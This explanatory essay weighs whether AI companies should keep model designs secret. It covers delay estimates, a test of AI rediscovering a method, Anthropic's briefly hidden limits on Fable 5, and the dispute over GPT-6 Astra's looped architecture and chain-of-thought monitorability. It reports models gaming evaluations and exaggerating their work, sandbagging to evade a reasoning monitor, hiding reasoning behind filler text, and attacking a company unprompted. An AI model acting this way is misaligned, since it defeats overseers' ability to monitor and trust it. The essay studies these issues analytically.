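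The issue came up again in 1979, when the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. Its author, the journalist Howard Morland, had worked out a design from public documents, according to the encyclopedia article *Nth Country Experiment*. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. By then, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs, so secrecy had not stopped governments with large weapons programmes. A group without such a programme could not have built the bomb from a magazine article.

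### Is computing power like fissile material?

Computing power plays a similar role in AI. It is expensive, requires specialised equipment and remains necessary however much someone knows about a model's design. Governments can also try to control it, as the US does by restricting exports of advanced chips.

But AI models differ from nuclear weapons in ways that matter for secrecy. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, while a developer can train a model once and then copy the weights cheaply. Leaked weights are therefore more like finished bombs that anyone with suitable hardware can duplicate. Computing power is also much easier to obtain than weapons-grade uranium, because companies rent it out for ordinary work.

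The biggest difference is that better designs and methods steadily reduce how much computing power a developer needs. For example, training a model that outperforms GPT-2 now costs a tiny fraction of what training GPT-2 did. Bomb designers can also save some material, but physics limits how much. A secret architecture is therefore more like a cheaper way to enrich uranium than like a bomb design.

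How long such a secret could hold others back depends on how much it saves and how fast everyone else improves. If other developers halve the computation they need every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, they make up for a missing s-fold saving in

8 × log₂(s) months

The largest saving from looping measured in *SMELT* was 18%, so s is 1/0.82, or about 1.22. Other developers would match that saving in 2.3 months. If progress is nine times slower, as Whitfill has argued it might be, they would need about 21 months. An advance as large as the transformer, with its estimated 352-fold saving, would take more than five and a half years to match even at the faster rate. These figures are rough because past progress includes rare breakthroughs as well as steady improvements, but they suggest that secrecy delays other developers by months for an ordinary improvement and could delay them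 by years for a breakthrough.

### Who benefits from publication

A delay makes people safer only if publication would have helped attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication helps attackers more in AI research more often than it does with software flaws. Both sides of the earlier dispute over GPT-2 had borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped make OpenGPT-2, objected that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

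Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can usually write a complete fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Attackers might also have found the flaw anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a discovery about door locks. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks all over the world.

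They expect many harmful uses of AI to be closer to the lock problem, because AI can imitate people. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People rely on voices to recognise each other, and no software update can change that habit. Programs that detect AI output help only up to a point. The developers of the text generator Grover found that when they removed the articles its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless they trained the detector on many of them.

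Publication makes the most difference to people who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe describe these people as being in a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into this zone depends on what a company publishes. Weights help people who can't afford to train a model. Code helps less skilled developers, since experts can write their own from a paper. A new scientific idea mainly helps strong research groups that had not thought of it. Publishing the architecture of Claude Mythos would therefore do little for an ordinary criminal, but it might help a rival company or a government with its own large computing centres.

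Publishing a model's design would do little for defenders either. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Similarly, knowing how many layers Mythos has doesn't help Firefox's maintainers fix a flaw. They need access to the model so they can use it to find flaws.

One answer to this argument is that Mythos's most worrying ability is hacking, which targets software rather than social habits. Firefox's developers have fixed hundreds of security bugs with the help of such models, so software defenders can often make the quick, complete repairs that Shevlane and Dafoe consider rare elsewhere in AI. Their general claim about AI research may therefore be too pessimistic for hacking. But users who install updates late remain vulnerable, and defenders again benefit from using the model, not from knowing its design.

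Another answer is that secrecy achieves little if someone else will soon publish the same idea. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise everyone can use the same excuse. That is a good reason for developers to agree on common rules, but it is less helpful to a single company when others don't follow them. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its methods and weights regardless of what Anthropic decides.

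Defenders also differ in what they could do without publication. Shevlane and Dafoe use Facebook as an example of a defender with enough researchers to make the relevant discoveries itself, so publication helps it less. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software don't have those resources. They would gain more than Facebook from openly released weights, but attackers would get the weights too. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest sharing some tools only within a trusted community. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview without having to reveal the model's architecture.

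## What is the case for keeping model designs secret?

Hiding a design can at most delay a capable rival. Supporters of secrecy argue that even a delay is valuable because it gives developers and defenders time to prepare before others have equally dangerous models. Whether they are right depends on how long the secret lasts and what people do with the extra time.

### Competition and safety

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's architecture, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI also planned to give more technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

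Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the company kept GPT-4's design secret mainly to stop rivals from quickly copying the model, and that safety would become important as models grew more capable. In another interview, which Fortune quoted two days later, he called safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

Outsiders can rarely tell the two motives apart, because both lead a company to hide the same things. Over time, though, the motives should lead to different decisions. Once anyone can download a model as capable as GPT-4, hiding GPT-4's design no longer protects the public. Meta released such a model in July 2024, yet OpenAI still hasn't confirmed the design. Fear that someone will copy GPT-4 can't explain this, although OpenAI may not want to reveal ideas it still uses in newer models. A company that cares mainly about safety should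 also be willing to show its design to independent experts who agree to keep it confidential.

Keeping a design secret delays attackers just as long whether the company's motive is profit or safety. But the public has less reason to rely on a company motivated by profit, which might publish or license a dangerous design as soon as that became more profitable.

### Why an idea can be worth more than a model

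Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known arguments for secrecy in 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that companies must protect not only their models' weights but also their *algorithmic secrets*, the technical breakthroughs they use to build models. He thought the secrets needed strong protection years before the weights did, because someone who stole GPT-4's weights would have a single model that soon went out of date, while someone who learned a better training method could use it in every later model.

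Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) every year. He expected that if American companies kept several years of this progress secret, their advantage would be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. At his rate, a tenfold advantage takes two years to build up and a hundredfold advantage takes four. By comparison, he thought US export controls on chips raised Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold.

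In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US research organisation, also see ideas as more useful than weights in some respects, because a stolen idea can improve one generation of models after another. But a thief can run stolen weights immediately, whereas using a stolen idea takes computing power, data and skilled engineers, or a buyer who has them. The researchers take no position on which ideas companies should keep secret.

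Aschenbrenner takes a historical example from nuclear physics. In 1940, Enrico Fermi found that graphite could slow neutrons so that a chain reaction can continue. The physicist Leo Szilard wanted the result kept from Germany, and Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish it. A few months later, the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work. The German project chose heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner calls a decisive mistake.

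Fermi's secrecy made a difference only because Bothe got the measurement wrong. Secrecy therefore protects best when others are likely to make a mistake that they can't easily detect. In AI, such mistakes may be more likely in practical details than in broad designs. For example, the looped model Huginn didn't train properly until its developers changed how it rescaled its hidden states.

The progress of Chinese companies since 2024 casts doubt on the size of Aschenbrenner's estimate. The best open models come from China and are roughly four to seven months behind closed ones. At the rate of progress he estimates, that lag is equivalent to a gap of only 1.5 to 2 times in computing power. However, Aschenbrenner predicted that China would stay competitive because American companies would fail to protect their secrets. A short lag fits that prediction too, so it can't show whether Chinese developers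 found the ideas themselves or obtained them from American companies.

His figure for the rate of progress is also disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post on an online forum, argues that many efficiency gains come from tuning for particular chips or a particular model size. Such gains eventually reach a limit, so they can't keep multiplying every year.

Even if Aschenbrenner is right, his argument applies more to training recipes than to architecture. He expected breakthroughs in reinforcement learning and in training on model-generated text. Hiding how many layers Claude Mythos has, or whether it loops, would do little to protect those breakthroughs.

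### Do companies guard their designs?

If ideas are as valuable as weights, companies should protect them at least as well. But the best-known security standard covers only weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), another RAND report, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the most capable governments. It identifies 38 methods of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

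Companies' own safety documents also focus on protecting weights. According to Aschenbrenner, Google DeepMind matched the security levels in its 2024 safety framework to RAND's levels for weights, and acknowledged that it had reached only the most basic one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists protections against the use of its models to make known chemical or biological weapons. The list includes controls against the theft of weights but does not mention the design. Anthropic also acknowledges that a determined and well-resourced government could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

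Protecting the weights also protects some of the design, but it doesn't stop an employee from describing an idea to a friend. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published what they call the first systematic plan for protecting ideas, based partly on a workshop with twenty experts. They found 44 ways ideas can leak. The experts thought spies and careless or disloyal employees posed a serious risk whatever the attacker's resources.

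The plan also has five levels. The first two are ordinary good practice, and the third adds programmes to detect disloyal employees and stricter limits on who can see what. At the top two levels, researchers might have to work in isolated, shielded buildings, undergo government-style background checks and accept restrictions on travel and communication. Companies might need government help to put these measures in place.

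The biggest weakness in the case for secrecy is probably that employees can take what they know to a competitor. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to recruit them. Theft can also be simple. He quotes a US indictment alleging that a Google employee pasted source files into a notes app, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account.

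Aschenbrenner answers that some firms do keep such secrets. People at trading firms told him they could give away their employer's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet the firms stay ahead. He thought thousands of people had access to AI companies' most important secrets, although perhaps only dozens needed the key details of any one breakthrough.

Reducing the number of people who know a secret could make a large difference. Suppose each of them has a 0.1% chance per month of passing it to a rival, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know the secret, the chance that it survives six months is

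0.999^(1,000 × 6) ≈ 0.2%

If only 50 people know it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.999^(50 × 6), or about 74%. These probabilities are invented. A company also can't always keep the group small. It can keep a trick for cleaning data within one team, but the engineers who train and run a model need to know its architecture. Trading firms can also pay departing employees to stay away from competitors for a time, but California, where several leading AI companies are based, bans most agreements not to work for a competitor.

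Strict security would also slow the company's own work, including safety research, as *Implications of the AI security gap* argues. Aschenbrenner accepts the slowdown because he would rather American companies work at 90% of their speed and keep their lead than work at full speed and lose the whole lead to theft.

### How much time a secret can buy

A simple model shows when a secret design delays a rival. Suppose the rival can work out the design and obtain the necessary chips at the same time, and starts training when both are ready. If the design takes D months and the chips take C months, training starts after

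max(D, C) months

Suppose D is six months if the design is secret and one month if the company publishes it. The delay from secrecy is then max(6, C) − max(1, C) months.

| Months needed to obtain chips | Training starts if the design is secret | Training starts if the design is public | Delay from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | month 6 | month 1 | 5 months |
| 3 | month 6 | month 3 | 3 months |
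| 5 | month 6 | month 5 | 1 month |
| 9 | month 9 | month 9 | none |

Secrecy therefore works best against rivals who already have plenty of computing power, such as large companies and governments. It does not delay a small group that needs nine months to find enough chips. Export controls can also make secrecy redundant. If they increase the time needed to obtain chips from three months to nine, they delay the rival by more than secrecy did, and secrecy then adds no further delay, though it would still be a useful backup if the controls failed.

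A leak can shorten the delay that secrecy causes, or eliminate it. Suppose the rival needs three months to obtain chips and one month to understand the design. If the design leaks after two months, the rival is ready after three, as early as if the company had published it at the start. If it leaks after four months, secrecy delays the rival by two months instead of three.

Rebuilding from a published design can also take much longer than a month. The first close copy of AlphaFold 3 appeared five months after Google DeepMind published detailed pseudocode, although that includes training time. If working out a published design takes four months and working out a secret one takes six, secrecy delays a copy by at most two months.

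The model can also underestimate the value of secrecy, because it is built on the assumption that the rival eventually finds an equally good design. A rival who doesn't find one has to train with an older, less efficient design. The largest saving from looping in the *SMELT* experiments was 18%, so a training run that takes nine months with a loop would take about eleven months on the same chips without one. If the secret design instead cut training time tenfold, the same run would take 90 months without it. Rivals with little computing power would then suffer most, because they couldn't make up the difference with more chips.

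### What people could do with the time

Defenders can use a delay to repair software before attackers have an equally capable model. For example, another three months would give Firefox's developers time to fix more flaws, and users who are slow to update time to install the fixes.

Keeping the architecture secret adds to this time only if rivals would otherwise have used it to catch up sooner. OpenAI apparently didn't need Anthropic's design to make a similar leap in hacking ability with GPT-5.5.

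Aschenbrenner was thinking of more powerful systems than Mythos. He expected AI to take over AI research and speed it up dramatically. During that period, a developer with a lead of one or two years could pause for six months to make sure its systems were safe, or use them to develop defences against new weapons. He thought competition would rule out caution if the lead were only one or two months. The two longest delays in the table, three and five months, fall between these cases. They could give a developer a few months for extra testing, but not the lead of a year or more that he wanted.

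### Could AI rediscover a secret method?

Secrecy is less useful if a rival can ask an AI model to work out the secret. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models can do this. The method to rediscover was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), recently published by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access.

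Neither model came close to matching SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and correcting for speed reduced the figure to 15%. Sol also seemed to have copied existing methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both exaggerated how new their methods were.

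Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original paper's results, and models also failed to match them when Epoch AI provided the paper.

This supports secrecy because the models couldn't find the method by themselves, and knowing it apparently helped Astra. But Astra was also a newer model than Sol, which may explain some of the difference. The failures by models that had the paper suggest that implementing a method is also difficult, so publishing one may help a rival less than it seems.

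The test also covers only one method, which concerns training, not architecture. Most serious rivals also employ human researchers, and human researchers found SDPO. A rival is therefore more likely to rediscover a secret than the models' results alone suggest.

These results may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye describe progress as "exceptionally fast", and both companies have since released stronger models. The AI company Prime Intellect also kept the competing models offline in a contest to improve the way training adjusts a network's weights. None of the models found a fundamentally new method, but the best, including Fable 5, were far ahead of the others at every stage of the research.

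In another contest, to train an image-recognition network as fast as possible, Anthropic's Fable added new ideas to the existing solution. The slightly older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. If AI reduced the time needed to work out a secret design from six months to two, secrecy would no longer delay a rival who needs three months to get chips. Epoch AI will need a different, unpublished method to test newer models fairly, because they already know SDPO.

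### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic briefly took secrecy further in June 2026, when it planned to hide how Fable 5 treated some users. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic would make Fable's answers less useful to users, without telling them, if they asked for help developing leading language models, such as building the systems that train them. It could do this by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's hidden states or making small changes to its weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

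Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers whose models might be just as dangerous but have weaker safeguards. Using Claude to build competing models already broke its terms of service, so the restriction also served its commercial interests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that both motives may have played a part but considers the restriction legitimate.

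Hiding such a restriction may hinder rivals more than openly refusing their requests. A rival who sees a refusal can reword the request or switch to another model, but one who doesn't notice the restriction may waste weeks on poor advice. Honest users can't detect the restriction either, so a researcher who gets a deliberately weakened answer may think it is the best the model can do. By contrast, users of a closed model know that its architecture is secret and can allow for that.

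Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers protested within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" and "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that such "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate AI's dangers to justify monopolies.

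Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction whether or not it was hidden. He argued that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own research, so the most advanced AI would keep improving while other developers fell further behind. His objection also applies to secret designs, because a company that uses its lead to build the next model sooner gives the public less time to prepare, even if its rivals take longer to catch up.

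Anthropic apologised the day after the release and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but made it visible. In its apps, Opus 4.8 now answers the affected requests, and Fable's users see a notice. API developers get a refusal with a reason, unless they have turned on automatic model switching. Rivals can now learn which requests Anthropic blocks, but other researchers no longer have to wonder whether it has secretly weakened an answer.

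## What does secrecy cost outside safety researchers and regulators?

A company that hides a model's design from rivals also hides it from people who want to check whether the model is safe. The issue became a public dispute in September 2026, when a leak suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a looped architecture. Safety researchers wanted to know whether the design made the model's reasoning harder to follow, but OpenAI gave them only one approximate figure.

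### The Astra leak

Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, or by having a second model read it. Outside researchers also used chains of thought to investigate an incident in July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that a lack of reasoning transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation".

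For some time, researchers had worried about losing this tool. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called it a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper.

On 1 September, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique used to improve the model would also make it reveal less of its thinking. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the report relied on an anonymous source and that the technique was recurrent depth, the kind of looping that Gomez proposes for Claude Mythos. Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed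 to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

Pachocki replied on X that confused reporting could set off "a race into unmonitorability". He wrote that OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, had a depth of computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra used looping. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to this post.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka, writing after the release, still described the looping as an officially unconfirmed rumour.

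### Why depth matters

Pachocki's figure refers to *serial depth*, the number of computing steps that must happen in sequence before the model writes its next token. Tomek Korbak explains in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that in an ordinary transformer, a result from an upper layer can reach the lower layers again only if the model first writes a token. A calculation that needs more sequential steps than one pass through the network allows therefore has to go through text, where a monitor can look for it.

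Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed measuring the longest chain of steps that avoids readable text, which they call *opaque serial depth*. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4·⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ s⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the hidden dimension and s the length of the text in tokens. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add numbers in pairs, so adding eight numbers takes only log₂ 8 = 3 rounds. For a looped network, each run of a layer counts separately toward L.

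If d is 4,096 and s is 131,072, each layer run contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps. The table applies this to four networks and shows the minimum number of tokens each would need for a calculation with 100,000 successive steps.

| Network | Layer runs per token | Opaque serial depth | Minimum tokens for 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, run once | 32 | 2,624 | 39 |
| 32 layers, looped twice | 64 | 5,248 | 20 |
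| 64 layers, run once | 64 | 5,248 | 20 |
| 32 layers, looped 32 times | 1,024 | 83,968 | 2 |

The network with 32 layers looped twice has the same depth as the one with 64 layers run once, so it can do as many steps without writing them out. Depth alone is therefore no reason to worry more about hidden reasoning in the looped network. The number of passes matters because a network that loops 32 times, as in the last row, could do almost the whole calculation before writing anything.

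A developer can also change the number of passes in a looped network without adding layers. Extra passes help only after suitable training, so outsiders would want to know how many passes OpenAI used both in training and in the released model.

Even a doubling of serial depth is large by past standards. Redwood Research estimates that serial depth would grow about 1.22-fold a year if training compute kept growing fivefold a year, so doubling would normally take three to four years. Other designs would increase it far more. If a model passed its hidden state straight into the next step instead of writing a token, a thousand such steps would multiply its depth by a thousand.

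### What "within a factor of two" leaves open

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so Pachocki compared one undisclosed number with another. He also chose a 2023 model, although safety researchers needed to know how Astra differed from the models they had been monitoring more recently.

Suppose GPT-4 had a depth of 100 units and OpenAI's last model before Astra had 70. Astra could then have a depth of 200, which is within a factor of two of GPT-4 but almost three times the depth of its predecessor. Redwood Research considers a two- or threefold increase possible, since OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. Astra could also be no deeper than its predecessor. Pachocki's statement is consistent with both cases, though it rules out the very deep loops that the critics feared most.

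Outsiders can't settle this by timing the model, because estimates from timing are off by about half on average, which is about as large as the difference to be detected.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published far more about Astra's behaviour than about its design. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI tested this by having a second model answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. When this monitor was given only the written reasoning, it did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. Astra often wrote little or no reasoning, and the difference shrank when it wrote more.

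OpenAI also tested whether Astra could control what it wrote while thinking, a skill that could let a model hide its intentions from a monitor. Among passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In one example, OpenAI told the models not to reason about a quiz question. Astra filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a desk, then answered correctly.

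In one test of dangerous knowledge, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose and avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, but nearly all of Sol's. In another test, telling Astra about the monitor made it write less, and some of its successful attacks came with no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of those attacks.

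The UK's AI Security Institute measured how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve without writing out any reasoning. Astra succeeded half the time on problems that would take a person about 30.9 minutes, while Sol did so on problems that would take a person 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Greenblatt, who found it "extremely concerning" that Astra seemed to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head".

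But Astra apparently can't yet disguise long calculations as innocent text. In the tests, OpenAI gave it mathematics problems that it could solve only with written reasoning, and told it to work on them secretly during a programming task. A monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always detected the secret work.

### Did the loop cause the decline?

The system card's section on data and training describes filtered data and reinforcement learning but not the architecture. OpenAI mentions architecture later, when it discusses Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and says it is quite confident that this change is "not differentially due to any architectural changes". The assurance covers only control, not Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning, which OpenAI says accompanied the change. That is the ability that extra depth would be most likely to improve.

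Kahn reported that Pachocki had promised more details about the architecture. Three days after the release, Pachocki acknowledged in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", but he did not mention looping. OpenAI had listed six updates to the system card by 29 September, none about the architecture.

Pachocki gives three causes for the decline. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them more capable even when they write no reasoning. None of these requires a loop, but the third is harder to separate from architecture, because a loop adds computation to every token and could be part of the reason a model does better without writing out its reasoning.

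Raschka also doubts that looping is to blame. A looped model can still write out a chain of thought, and the loop only adds computation before each token. He points out that OpenAI has hidden most of its models' reasoning from users since o1, so any loss mainly affects the company's own staff. He notes that written reasoning never fully described what happened inside a model. Redwood Research interprets the same results differently. It says the cause is unclear, but the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

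OpenAI could test this by training two smaller models that differed only in depth and comparing how much each could do without writing. Outsiders can run this experiment on open models, but they can't know whether the result applies to Astra. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) calls this the credit assignment problem, in which researchers can observe what a closed system does but can't reliably tell which part of it is responsible. A closed model can prove that an ability exists, but the paper concludes that it is not good enough for studying the mechanisms behind that ability.

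Many critics worried less about Astra itself than about what would follow. Kahn reports that several experts expected that OpenAI's decision would make looping normal, leading other companies to adopt it and go further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. This objection applies even if Astra's loop did no harm. It is weaker if deep loops remain inefficient, as they have been in most open models, because companies would have little reason to add more passes.

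### What outsiders lost

Without a description from OpenAI, the public had to rely on accounts that were partly wrong. Kahn wrote that looped transformers could match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, far more than the 18% that *SMELT* measured in a careful comparison. He also wrote that the final answer was a looped transformer's only output in natural language. A few sentences from OpenAI could have corrected both points.

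The secrecy didn't keep the main fact from rivals either. Looping had been public since 2018, but other companies learned from the leak that OpenAI apparently considered it worth using in its best model. They could act on that without knowing the details, as they had after o1. Safety researchers needed details such as the number of passes and did not get them.

The missing details also make OpenAI's evidence of good behaviour harder to interpret. In a simulation of 54,218 programming tasks, Astra's actions received 34 serious warnings and Sol's received 73. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' chains of thought. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline in monitorability undermines such results, since a model that writes less of its reasoning down could receive fewer warnings without behaving better. Shorter chains of thought probably don't explain the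 whole difference, because Astra also did better in tests where OpenAI could check its actions directly. For example, it never attacked a decoy system that Sol attacked in 55.4% of runs.

Outside testers had some problems that knowing the architecture would not have solved. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison. The AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in long hacking tests. OpenAI could have given these testers the extra time and fuller transcripts they needed without revealing how many layers Astra has.

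### Publishing one number

A company can disclose information relevant to safety without publishing its model's design. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), which appeared a week after Astra's release, calls for companies to report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Reporting on prototypes would let researchers respond before a company had built its products around a new design.

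The proposal avoids the main weakness of Pachocki's figure. Companies would ideally state the depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated the same way, so anyone could check the baseline. Outside evaluators would verify the report, but they might not need to see the architecture. They could interview employees and give them a confidential way to report false figures.

A rival would learn little from such a number. In the worked example, a depth of 5,248 could come from 32 layers looped twice or 64 layers run once, and a rival couldn't use it to work out anything about the training data or the experts. Companies would still give up some intellectual property, as Redwood acknowledges, but a rival would need much more to build the model.

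A single depth figure can also mislead. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers runs two 100-step normalisation procedures, adding 12,200 steps in total. These steps only rescale 16 numbers at a time and use no learned weights, so they can't contain hidden reasoning. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in its definition of depth. Depth also doesn't measure how clearly a model writes. A company could report an unchanged depth while its model learned to write less and control its reasoning better, as Astra did, so Redwood also asks companies to publish monitorability tests and let outsiders review them.

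OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried publishing one number for a different purpose. In November 2026, OpenAI released a record of its models' *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and proposed using that measure to limit how far AI exceeds human ability. The evaluation group METR calculated from the record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in previous years. Outsiders could therefore learn about the pace of progress without knowing any model's architecture.

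Anthropic published its own figures on 4 December, but its co-founder Jared Kaplan warned that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Pretraining loss also doesn't show whether people can follow a model's reasoning. Each figure measures only what it was designed to measure, so outsiders need a say in which figures companies publish. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI was discussing "potential concrete standards" with outside organisations.

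### What the law requires

Companies can also describe a design to regulators in confidence. European law asks for this, while the main American state laws do not.

| Law | What it requires about architecture | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A description of the architecture and the number of parameters | The EU's AI Office on request, and companies that build on the model |
| EU code of practice, for the most capable models | A high-level description in a safety report | The AI Office |
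| California's SB 53 | Nothing specific | No one |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Nothing specific | No one |

The EU's requirements leave room for vague answers. The code's standard form gives "a transformer architecture" as an example description, which a company could write about a looped model without lying. The safety report is more useful. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the code turns the monitorability reporting that Pachocki and his co-authors called for in 2025 into a filing to the AI Office. The code's examples of relevant information include new architectures that greatly improve capability and reasoning that has become harder for people to read, so an official could ask whether the two are connected. But the filing is confidential, so it would not help independent researchers or settle a public argument like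 the one over Astra.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. Developers may remove trade secrets from these documents. New York also requires safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. A company could comply with both laws without saying whether its model loops or how many steps it can perform before writing a token. Officials might learn about a risky design only after it had contributed to an incident.

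A draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, *Transformer* reported in December 2026. If the evaluators could see the code, they could count Astra's passes and check Pachocki's figure. They could also ask for the comparison between shallow and deep models that outsiders can't run. The public would still have to trust the evaluators' conclusions, but would no longer have to rely only on the company or an anonymous source.
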